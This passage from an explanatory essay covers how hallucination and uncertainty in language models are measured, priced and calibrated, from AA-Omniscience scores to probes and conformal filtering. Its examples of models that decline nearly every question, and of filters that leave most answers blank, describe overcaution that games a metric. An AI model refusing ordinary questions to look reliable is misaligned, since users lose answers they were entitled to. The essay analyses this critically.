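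net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets zero.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which people easily misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

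The denominator leaves out right answers, so the rate is the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partly correct one. Three hypothetical models, each asked 100 questions, illustrate how the rate works.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 25% |
| Bold | 80 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 100% |
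| Refuser | 2 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 1% |

The refuser has by far the best hallucination rate and is useless. Something similar happened on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard of September 2026, where MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It has about one billion parameters, tiny by frontier standards. A model that small can answer few questions correctly, so it can have achieved that rate only by declining nearly all the others.

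The rate can also mislead in the other direction. The website Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, and concluded that it gave about 1.5 wrong answers for every right one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right. It answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, or roughly 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. That is still a lot of errors, and it implies a net score of only about 20.

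The best net scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the top model scored about 5. In April 2026 Doroshenko, who tracks model rankings in a newsletter, listed Claude Opus 4.7 second with 26. By September GPT-6 Astra led with 44. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

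The last step compares scores on different question sets, because version 1.1 left out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on the new set, so the change probably doesn't explain the higher top score. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 43 on the old questions and 46 on the new ones. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the scores either, since 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the published questions than on the ones the company keeps private.

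Results on the new leaderboard also depend heavily on the choice of measure. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score implies that it gets about 22% of questions wrong. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, with 37% declined or partly right. If the benchmark deducted three points for each error instead of one, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 close to zero, assuming neither changed its behaviour.

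Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three by net score, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%. Its hallucination rate is low partly because it declines to answer a large share of the questions, though a far smaller share than the one-billion-parameter model declines.

### Whether a leading index changed what developers build

Kalai and colleagues argue that specialised hallucination tests will have little effect while the main rankings reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has since provided a partial test of that argument. Its Intelligence Index, which developers and journalists often cite, combines several benchmarks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the index dropped three conventional benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, and added several new ones, including AA-Omniscience.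 The index has kept AA-Omniscience, and the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists v1.1 of it as one of nine evaluations in version 5.0.1.

Net scores have risen since then, which is consistent with developers having responded, but greater knowledge also raises the net score. Comparing GPT-5.5 with Carbon helps separate these explanations. GPT-5.5 answered about 57% of all questions correctly and 37% incorrectly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Nearly all of Carbon's lead in net score therefore comes from declining to answer when it would have been wrong. The comparison is rough because the models come from different companies and faced different versions of the question set.

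GPT-5.5 is also the best counterevidence, because it came first on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index despite its 86% hallucination rate. It scored 60 points, and its two nearest rivals scored 57 each, according to Live in the Future. The penalty in one part of the composite index was too weak to keep a model that guessed heavily out of first place. Fable 5.1, released months later, still gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

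Some developers had begun to discourage guessing before the AA-Omniscience index existed. GPT-5-mini, which declined 63% of SimpleQA questions, belongs to a family that OpenAI released in August 2025, three months before the index. Kalai and colleagues also note that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and that Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. The index may well have strengthened this change, but nobody has shown that it caused any. Showing that would take evidence from inside the companies about how they choose between versions of a model.

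### Testing chatbots on ordinary questions

AA-Omniscience consists of specialist questions with short answers. In October 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began publishing tests closer to everyday use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They then marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits, so a well-placed caveat can improve its mark.

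Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A handful of answers were plainly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. With only 22 questions, all judged from a British standpoint, the study gives better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of how often they occur. A right/wrong grader could easily miss the regional errors, because an answer that is correct for England becomes misleading when it doesn't say that it applies only there.

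Google DeepMind measured consistency on a larger scale in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026), which contains 544 prompts that people find easy, some with images. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions each. The researchers chose starting prompts that were simple and relatable, and on which a frontier model's failure would be surprising.

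A study of 18 models compared a lenient score with a strict one. The lenient score credits a family of related prompts if the model succeeds at least once, while the strict score requires it to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and had a perfect lenient score. Their strict scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon third. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

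Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap at the top. A model that is right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will get four attempts in a row right only 92% of the time. The gap still matters because someone who uses a model all day makes far more than four requests. Vision errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

The exam doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Its scores are pass rates, which normally count an abstention as a failure, so a model that is uncertain how many mugs there are still does best by guessing. That scoring is defensible for questions this easy, since a user would rightly regard "I don't know" as a failure too. Repeated attempts can indicate uncertainty, though. If a model's counts differ between attempts, at least one is wrong, and in the SimpleQA experiment the consistency check had the model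 abstain based on this kind of disagreement.

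## What uncertainty estimates cost in computation

In the consistency check on SimpleQA, each model answered every question twice, which roughly doubles the computation per answer. Other ways of estimating uncertainty range from almost no extra computation to several times the amount used to train the model. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, sorts them into three cost classes. Low-cost methods use numbers the model has already produced, or make one call to it. Medium-cost methods call the model several times or use another model to compare its answers. High-cost methods train or fine-tune a model, or keep several models running.

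### Averaging over many possible networks

A trained network is one setting of its parameters, or weights, but many other settings would have fitted the training data about as well. Bayesian inference takes them all into account. It gives each setting θ a probability based on the training data D, then averages their predictions for a question x:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dθ

The formula that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty needs the same distribution, p(θ | D). Nobody can calculate the integral over it exactly for a large network. The most faithful substitute is a simulation that moves through the space of possible weights and collects samples, going through the whole training set at every step. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used 512 TPUs, Google's specialised AI processors, to run such a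 simulation on networks that classified pictures and film reviews. Those networks were many thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

Assuming that the distribution is a bell curve centred on the trained weights takes less computation. But a complete bell curve records how every pair of weights varies together, and a model with 7 billion weights has about 25 billion billion pairs. Practical versions therefore leave out most of the pairs or apply the curve to a small part of the network. Laplace-LoRA, for example, applies it only to adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. That makes the calculation feasible, but it treats everything the model learned in pretraining as certain.

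Other researchers apply the curve only to the network's last layer. The operator then runs the rest of the network once per prediction and repeats only the last layer with different weights. This saves a lot of computation but misses any uncertainty that arises in earlier layers.

Deep ensembles replace the distribution with a few complete models, each trained from a different random starting point. With five models, training and answering both take five times as much computation. A company whose training run costs $100 million would spend $500 million on training. Developers can instead train several adapters for one shared model, which takes much less computation, but every answer still needs a pass through the network for each adapter. Because the adapters share a pretrained model, they are also likely to share its errors.

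Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in the network at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Operators normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same question perhaps ten times with different units missing, and measures how much the predictions vary. Each answer therefore takes about ten times as much computation. Ou and colleagues put the method in the high class because it needs a network trained with dropout, so a developer who left it out would have to train again.

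### Sampling several answers

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Nature* as a way of detecting hallucinations, requires no change to the network. A smaller language model groups the sampled answers by meaning, comparing them in pairs and putting two in the same group if each implies the other. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so checking both directions takes up to 90 comparisons, but each takes little compute because the model is small.

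Suppose the question is where someone was born, and six of the answers mean Lyon, three mean Paris and one means Nice. Using these shares as probabilities, the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 · log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 · log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1) = 1.3 bits

The full method weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to its answers instead of just counting them.

A model's samples can all agree on a false answer, however many the operator pays for. If a model gives the same false birthplace ten times, the semantic entropy of those answers is zero. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that repeating a prompt measures a model's confidence in itself, and that even an impressive model can be confidently wrong.

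### Token probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for each token it writes, so saving these probabilities takes almost no extra computation. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, called the sequence probability. This penalises long answers. A 500-token answer with a probability of 99% per token has a sequence probability of 0.7%, while a five-token answer at 90% per token has one of 59%. Perplexity, a related measure, corrects for length by averaging over the tokens. With both measures, different wordings of the same answer count as different answers, which makes a model look less sure than it is.

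Even so, these measures do surprisingly well for methods that need no extra computation. Ou and colleagues tested 16 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming problems, using direct answers without written reasoning. They ranked the methods by average performance on four small open models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The top two methods need several samples and measure how closely the answers agree. Sequence probability, which needs no extra computation, came third, ahead of semantic entropy.

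The differences between methods on individual tests can be small. AUROC, a common measure, is the chance that a method gives a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On trivia questions put to the smallest Qwen model, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.68, semantic entropy 0.70 and perplexity 0.71. However, none of the methods produced scores that could be read as probabilities. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.52 for sequence probability, 0.66 for semantic entropy and 0.74 for perplexity. An operator could use the scores to decide which answers to check first, but would need labelled data to convert them into calibrated probabilities.

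### Reading the network's activations

The case for probes is that a model's internal state may contain information about uncertainty that is missing from its text. The network computes token probabilities from its activations, and the tokens it picks determine the answer's meaning. Liang and colleagues argue that each step can lose information. In an illustration based on a small Qwen model, the sampled answers to a mathematics question all gave the same wrong result, so semantic uncertainty was low, but the activations lay close to a pattern associated with uncertainty.

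*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a probe for this kind of information and reports how much computation it used. The probe divides an answer into short claims and gives each one an uncertainty score. In "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", it might give "Polish physicist" a score of 0.08 and "1901", which should be 1903, a score of 0.81.

To create the probe's training data for Qwen3-14B, an open model with about 15 billion parameters, the researchers collected 20,000 prompts and had the model write one main answer and 20 further samples for each. Claude Opus 4.6 then split each main answer into claims and judged whether each sample supported, contradicted or didn't mention each claim. A claim's uncertainty is the number of samples that contradict it divided by the number that either support or contradict it. If 12 samples support a claim,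 4 contradict it and 4 don't mention it, its uncertainty is 4/16, or 25%. The probe learns to predict this figure from the model's activations for the main answer, so it needs no extra samples once trained.

| Step | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Writing 21 answers to each of 20,000 prompts | About 40 GPU-hours |
| Splitting and checking claims, in about 700,000 calls to Claude | About $1,000 |
| Recording activations | About half a GPU-hour |
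| Training the probe | 2.7 to 9.3 hours on one Nvidia H100, depending on the model |
| Scoring one answer | Less than 0.06 seconds, on top of 2 to 5 seconds of writing |

Scoring adds less than 3% to the time each answer takes. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the whole set-up for Qwen3-14B costs about $1,150. Parts of that estimate are probably too low. It implies about 0.14 cents per Claude call, which is very little for a frontier model that has to read an answer and assess several claims. The table also counts only one training run, although the researchers tried 24 to 28 configurations for each model. At 9.3 hours each, 28 runs would cost nearly $800. Even at several times the reported figure, the set-up would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

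On Qwen3-14B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for SelfCheckGPT (which compares ten samples), 0.60 for token probabilities and 0.59 for the model's stated confidence. This comparison favors the probe because the labels record disagreement between samples, which the researchers trained it to predict. A fairer test used 2,000 claims that people had checked, of which 18.6% were wrong. After discarding the fifth of claims that each method rated most uncertain, the error rate among the rest was 10.5% for the probe, 15.2% for token probabilities and 16.1% for SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT was still at a disadvantage because it gave every claim in an answer the same score.

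Because the labels come from agreement among samples, the probe has the same weakness as repeated sampling. If Qwen makes the same false claim in all 20 samples, the training data label it as certain. Zhang and colleagues warn that readers may assume someone has verified any text the probe doesn't flag.

Using a probe requires access to a model's activations. The developer of a closed model has that access, as does anyone who runs an open one, but an ordinary customer querying a company's servers does not. Each model also needs its own probe. The best layers to read differed between models, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the data collection and training for each of the five they tested. A developer would presumably have to recheck the probe, and perhaps retrain it, after every significant update to the model.

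It is less clear how well a probe works on new topics. The test prompts came from the same five sources as the training prompts, in the same proportions, so the scores above are weak evidence of how well a probe would work for a hospital or law firm whose questions look different. In older work, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they would know an answer. The skill partly carried over to other tasks, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

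### The bill for a million answers

Suppose a model is priced at $20 per million output tokens. A million answers of 500 tokens each use 500 million tokens and cost $10,000. Ten extra samples per answer add 5 billion tokens and raise the cost to $110,000, while a probe that adds 3% raises it to $10,300.

| Method | Cost class | Before answering | Computation per answer | Million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
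| Ensemble of five | High | Five training runs | 5× | $50,000 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | High | One run, with dropout | 10× | $100,000 |
| Semantic entropy, ten extra samples | Medium | Nothing extra | 11× | $110,000 |
| Probe | High | Data and hours of training | 1.03× | $10,300 |
| Token probabilities | Low | Nothing extra | About 1× | $10,000 |

These figures use the list price as a stand-in for the company's cost, which is probably lower. They exclude input tokens and the small model that groups the answers, and they assume the main model writes no reasoning before it answers. If it wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning each time, every bill would be five times as large, and the ten extra samples would add $500,000 instead of $100,000.

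The cost classes of Ou and colleagues describe the kind of work a method requires, so they are a poor guide to how much it costs. A probe is in the same class as an ensemble of frontier models because both involve training, yet for a busy service the probe costs far less than semantic entropy, a medium-class method. The probe's set-up cost matters only to low-volume users. Generating the SpanUQ training answers with a model priced at $20 per million tokens would cost about $1,900, bringing the total to around $3,000. Since ten extra samples cost 10 cents per answer, the probe would become cheaper than sampling after roughly 30,000 answers.

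A company can also combine methods. If it ran the probe on every answer and took ten extra samples only for the fifth that the probe scored as most uncertain, the million answers would cost about $30,300, including $20,300 for the uncertainty estimates. The extra samples would not catch errors that the probe had missed.

### Why more computation cannot separate ignorance from ambiguity

A training text might contain thousands of questions, each with a single answer, which is A or B about equally often. Each question might have one right answer, with nothing in the question to help the model work out which it is. Or both answers might always be valid, with people choosing between them at random. The text looks the same either way, so a model that minimises its log score will learn to give A and B equal probability on any new question of this kind.

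The model should abstain in the first world, where it lacks information about the answer, but can pick either answer in the second, where there is nothing more to learn. Its predictions are identical in both worlds, so nothing computed from them can distinguish the two. Drawing a thousand samples only measures the same 50/50 split more precisely. An ensemble may not help either. If all its members have learned to predict 50/50, they agree perfectly, and the formula based on their disagreement gives zero epistemic uncertainty even in the first world.

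A second answer to the same question from an independent source would help. In the first world the two answers would always match, and in the second they would match half the time. Getting that second answer requires more data. Extra samples from the model can't replace it, because they are drawn from the probabilities the model already assigns.

The argument is about questions that give no other clue, but real questions often give one. "Name a prime number" allows several answers, while "What is her birthday?" allows only one. Popular questions also appear many times in training text. A capable model could learn to use both kinds of evidence, but a method that reduces the model's predictions to a single uncertainty score discards the distinction.

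Experiments show that this is a practical problem. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) reports that *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) found that uncertainty methods can drop to nearly random performance when questions have real aleatoric uncertainty. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues also tested 16 methods on five models, using three versions of 539 questions. The first version had one right answer. The second accepted any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out a key detail from the first, so nobody could answer it without asking what the questioner meant.

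Their score measures how well a method picks out bad responses to discard. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one, and a response to an ambiguous question counts as good only if the model asks for clarification. These are averages over the five models:

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
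| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density, which combines sampled answers with their probabilities, did best when each question had one right answer, but its score fell by more than a third when several answers were valid. Semantic entropy took ten times the computation of sequence probability but beat it by only about 0.01 in every column.

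The methods overestimated uncertainty on questions with several right answers and underestimated it on ambiguous questions. If a question has N equally good answers, a model that has learned all of them gives each a probability of 1/N. An uncertainty score based on the logarithm of that probability is then log N, which grows with the number of right answers. On the ambiguous questions, the models hardly ever asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. Changing the abstention threshold to reduce one of these errors would increase the other.

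Goloburda and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the sources of uncertainty separately, because each calls for a different response. A model that lacks knowledge should abstain or look something up, one that faces an ambiguous request should ask a question, and one with several good answers should give one of them. Their dataset is small, and they tested no models that reason before answering. The scores for stated confidence also varied widely between models. On questions with one right answer, it scored 0.86 for GPT-4.1 and 0.43 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so this method, which takes little computation, may become more useful as models improve.

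### Do models act on their own confidence?

An uncertainty estimate is of little use if it doesn't affect whether the model answers. A Google DeepMind study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* investigated whether models already use an internal sense of confidence to decide whether to answer. According to the Austrian newspaper Heute, the researchers tested several models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in four phases. The models first answered multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain. Once they could abstain, they were more likely to do so when their internal confidence was low, as if applying an unstated threshold.

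A correlation like that could have another cause, such as the difficulty of the questions. So in the third phase the researchers used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a network's activations while it runs. When they strengthened the activity associated with confidence, the model abstained less, and when they suppressed it, the model abstained more. This is much better evidence than the correlation that confidence helps cause the decision to abstain. It doesn't show that the threshold is right for any particular user, or that the confidence is justified.

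A model may also have more than one kind of confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) separated the activity in Gemma 4 31B linked to stated confidence from the activity linked to token probabilities. Steering only the part specific to stated confidence towards low confidence clearly increased how often the model abstained. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model rarely abstained in the first place. The confidence a model reports may therefore reflect how likely it is to commit to an answer more than how likely that answer is to be right. An operator who filters answers by stated confidence could then be keeping the ones the model was most likely to commit to, including wrong ones.

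### Agents that take many steps

According to Heute, the DeepMind researchers consider this ability crucial for AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, for example by searching for files, editing them and running programs. Each step builds on earlier ones, so a small error in confidence can become a large one. Suppose an agent assigns 99% confidence to each of 20 steps but is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, those confidence levels imply an 82% chance of success, while the true chance is 36%. The gap grows from 4 percentage points per step to 46 for the whole task. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes will do better, but an overconfident agent has less reason to look for them.

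Sampling whole runs multiplies a cost that is already large. A run of 100 steps with 500 output tokens each costs $1 at the earlier price, so a million runs cost $1 million, and ten extra runs for each would bring the total to $11 million. The true cost would be higher because this calculation ignores input tokens, and an agent usually rereads much of its earlier work at every step. Runs are also harder to compare than short answers. In two runs, an agent may fix the same software fault by editing different files, or reach the same conclusion by contradictory reasoning.

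Some runs can't be repeated, because an operator can't send an email or make a payment eleven times to see whether the outcomes agree. Sampling then has to take place in a simulated copy of the system or stop before the action. It may make more sense to sample only at steps with serious consequences. If there are 10 of these among the 100 steps and the agent drafts ten extra versions of each, it writes another 100 steps' worth of text, and the run costs $2 instead of $11. But something has to identify those ten steps in advance, and the check would miss an early mistake that looked harmless.

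Probes avoid most of this computation because they can score every step as the agent writes it. They work less well when several agents pass results to one another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could attach an uncertainty score to each claim it hands over, to show which ones need checking. But they calibrated their scores separately for each model, so 0.9 from one model's probe may not mean the same as 0.9 from another's. They leave open how to make the scores comparable and how to stop one agent's misplaced confidence from spreading to the rest.

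## What labelled data can and cannot guarantee

Turning uncertainty scores into probabilities takes labelled data, meaning answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest conversion is temperature scaling. Before a network gives probabilities for a list of options, it computes a raw number for each one, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same positive number T, the temperature:

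pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

To find the temperature T, an engineer collects labelled questions that the model never trained on and records the model's logits for each. She tries different values of T and keeps the one with the best average log score. She then divides the logits for every new question by it. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

Suppose the logits for three options are 4, 2 and 1. Unscaled, they give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. Dividing them by a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to 63%, 23% and 14%. The order stays the same, so temperature scaling can't reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. It also takes almost no computation, because it fits only one number. Guo and colleagues found it the fastest of the corrections they tested, and often the most effective.

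Temperature scaling can't help a model distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. The overconfident model in the first section's invented example gave 95% confidence to every answer and was right 60% of the time. If each answer is treated as simply right or wrong, a temperature of about 7.3 would lower 95% to 60%. This would reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.35 to zero, but the model would then give every answer the same 60% confidence, like the example's flat model, and would still be no help in choosing between answers.

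The method also needs the model's probabilities, which Yang and colleagues note are often unavailable to people who use a model through a company's servers. Those users could instead rescale the confidence given in the model's replies. But if that confidence is always 100%, as it apparently was for the model trained with a right/wrong reward on HotpotQA, no temperature will change it.

A single temperature can also hide differences between topics. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to all its answers and is right 90% of the time in history but 70% in tax law. A temperature fitted on equal numbers of questions from each subject lowers its confidence to 80%, which is correct on average but ten points too low in history and ten points too high in tax law. The right temperature is 1 for history and about 2.6 for tax law. An engineer with labels only for history can't discover this difference,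 so she needs fresh labels when the topic changes.

### How many labels a check takes

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether answers given at 90% confidence really are right 90% of the time, to within two percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error for a measured accuracy is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n the number of labelled answers. Setting this to 0.02 gives

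n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 865

That covers one confidence group in one subject. Repeating the check in 20 subjects takes about 17,300 labelled answers. Checking answers given at 50% confidence takes about 2,400 labelled answers per subject, and halving the margin of error to one percentage point quadruples each of these numbers.

Checking calibration takes more labels for better models. For answers at 99% confidence, a margin of two points is of little use because it is twice the expected error rate. Matching the relative precision of the 90% group requires a margin of 0.2 points and about 9,500 labels. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) argues that it is a general law that better models need more labels, and that calibration is harder to measure than accuracy. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at about 0.028 for ECE and 0.006 for accuracy.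 The theory behind the ECE figure leaves out a constant factor, and the paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, so the gap between the two figures is only a rough guide.

Wang also explains that computation can't replace labels because a model's output can look the same whether or not its confidence matches its accuracy, so checking the output alone can't distinguish the two cases. Consistency checks expose some errors in practice, but measuring how many they miss requires labels.

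### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the model's confidence alone. It returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For multiple-choice questions it works as follows:

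1. Collect n labelled questions that the model did not train on. These are the calibration set.
2. Score each question as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so that a high score means a bad miss.
3. Choose a target coverage of 1 − α, the share of sets that should contain the right answer. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q̂.
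4. For each new question, return every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

If nine calibration questions have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.90, and the target is 80%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.65, so q̂ is 0.65, and the method keeps every option with a probability of at least 35%. If the model gives four options 48%, 37%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two. If it gives one option 92%, the set contains only that option.

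The guarantee comes from counting. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The set misses the right answer only when the new score ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 20% chance. In general,

1 − α ≤ P(set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores tie.

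The guarantee would hold even if the model were bad and its scores were random noise, but the sets would be large and useless. It does require new cases to resemble the calibration cases, and the coverage it guarantees is an average over all the calibration sets someone might have drawn. With one set of nine questions, the true coverage could easily be 12 points away from 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which at a 90% target typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

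### An average over cases

A method with 95% coverage across all cases can still fail every time for a particular group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient what range of improvement in blood pressure to expect. Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients and wrong for every patient under 25, if those under 25 make up no more than 5% of the total.

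Each patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people exactly like them. Barber and colleagues restate a proof, which they credit to Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014), that no useful method can offer this without further assumptions. When inputs vary continuously, a method with that guarantee would have to give ranges of infinite average width at almost every input. None of the doctor's earlier patients matches the new one exactly, and without assumptions the new patient's outcome could differ sharply from those of similar patients.

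Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude method achieves this by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. It then fails for at most 0.5% of patients, and even if they all belong to the same tenth, that is only 5% of the subgroup. This makes the ranges much wider, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions.

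The theorem about continuous inputs doesn't strictly apply to prompts, because they are made of discrete tokens. But a long prompt rarely occurs twice, so an operator is in much the same position as the doctor.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, calibrated one threshold for long answers about inventions and landmarks. Coverage met the target on average, but it was too high for inventions and too low for landmarks. A threshold that varied with the prompt brought both closer to the target, but did not guarantee coverage for each prompt. This took more labelled data, because they needed one part to learn the adjustment and another to calibrate the result. They generated 300 answers per category, three times as many as in the earlier dataset they built on.

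If an operator knows the groups in advance, she can calibrate each one separately and get a guarantee for each. At 1,000 labelled answers per group, 20 subject areas would require 20,000.

### Deleting claims to meet a target

A long answer can't be chosen from a short list of options. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes the usual adaptation, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024. The operator splits an answer into separate claims, scores each claim for its risk of being wrong, and deletes those above a calibrated threshold. This guarantees that at least a chosen percentage of the shortened answers, such as 95%, will contain no false claim.

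*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested this on two small models that searched for documents up to three times before answering. Between 56% and 76% of answers contained only supported claims without filtering, and between 96% and 97% did when filtered with a 95% target. How good those results are also depends on the size of the set, which here is the number of claims left in the answer.

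| Model and questions | Claims kept, 80% target | Claims kept, 95% target | Answers not blank, 95% target | Fully supported if not blank, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 68% | 8% | 22% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 83% | 15% | 32% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 63% | 28% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini, HotpotQA | 53% | 5% | 11% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini, Natural Questions | 45% | 4% | 10% | 72% |
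| GPT-4o mini, TriviaQA | 81% | 31% | 48% | 95% |

A blank answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4o mini met the 95% target by leaving nine out of ten answers blank. Of the answers that weren't blank, 28% contained an unsupported claim.

Most of the claims the filter deleted there were probably sound. At the 80% target, it kept 45% of GPT-4o mini's claims, and 87% of those were supported, so at least 39% of all the claims were supported. At the 95% target, the supported claims it kept made up less than 4% of the total. Raising the target from 80% to 95% therefore removed about nine in ten of the supported claims kept at 80%.

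Some of this loss comes from a shortage of labels. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers at a time. At a 95% target, the rule ranks the thresholds those answers needed from loosest to strictest and selects position 31 × 0.95, rounded up to 30, which is the strictest. One unusual answer can therefore determine how much the filter deletes from all the others. A larger calibration set would probably help, but only to a limited extent. At a 90% target, where the rule picks the third-strictest threshold, the filter still removed between 40% and 80% of claims.

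Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found many empty answers at high factuality targets in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, and they point out that a filter can delete claims but not correct them. They then calibrated a threshold on 50 examples written by GPT-4 and labelled by humans, and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. A developer who changes models may therefore have to label a new calibration set.

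### What checking an answer costs

Marking a multiple-choice exam costs almost nothing once someone has written the answer key, but checking a long answer means splitting it into claims and looking for evidence on each. The SpanUQ probe's automated labels cost about 5 cents per answer, but they record whether samples agree with each other, not whether the answer is true.

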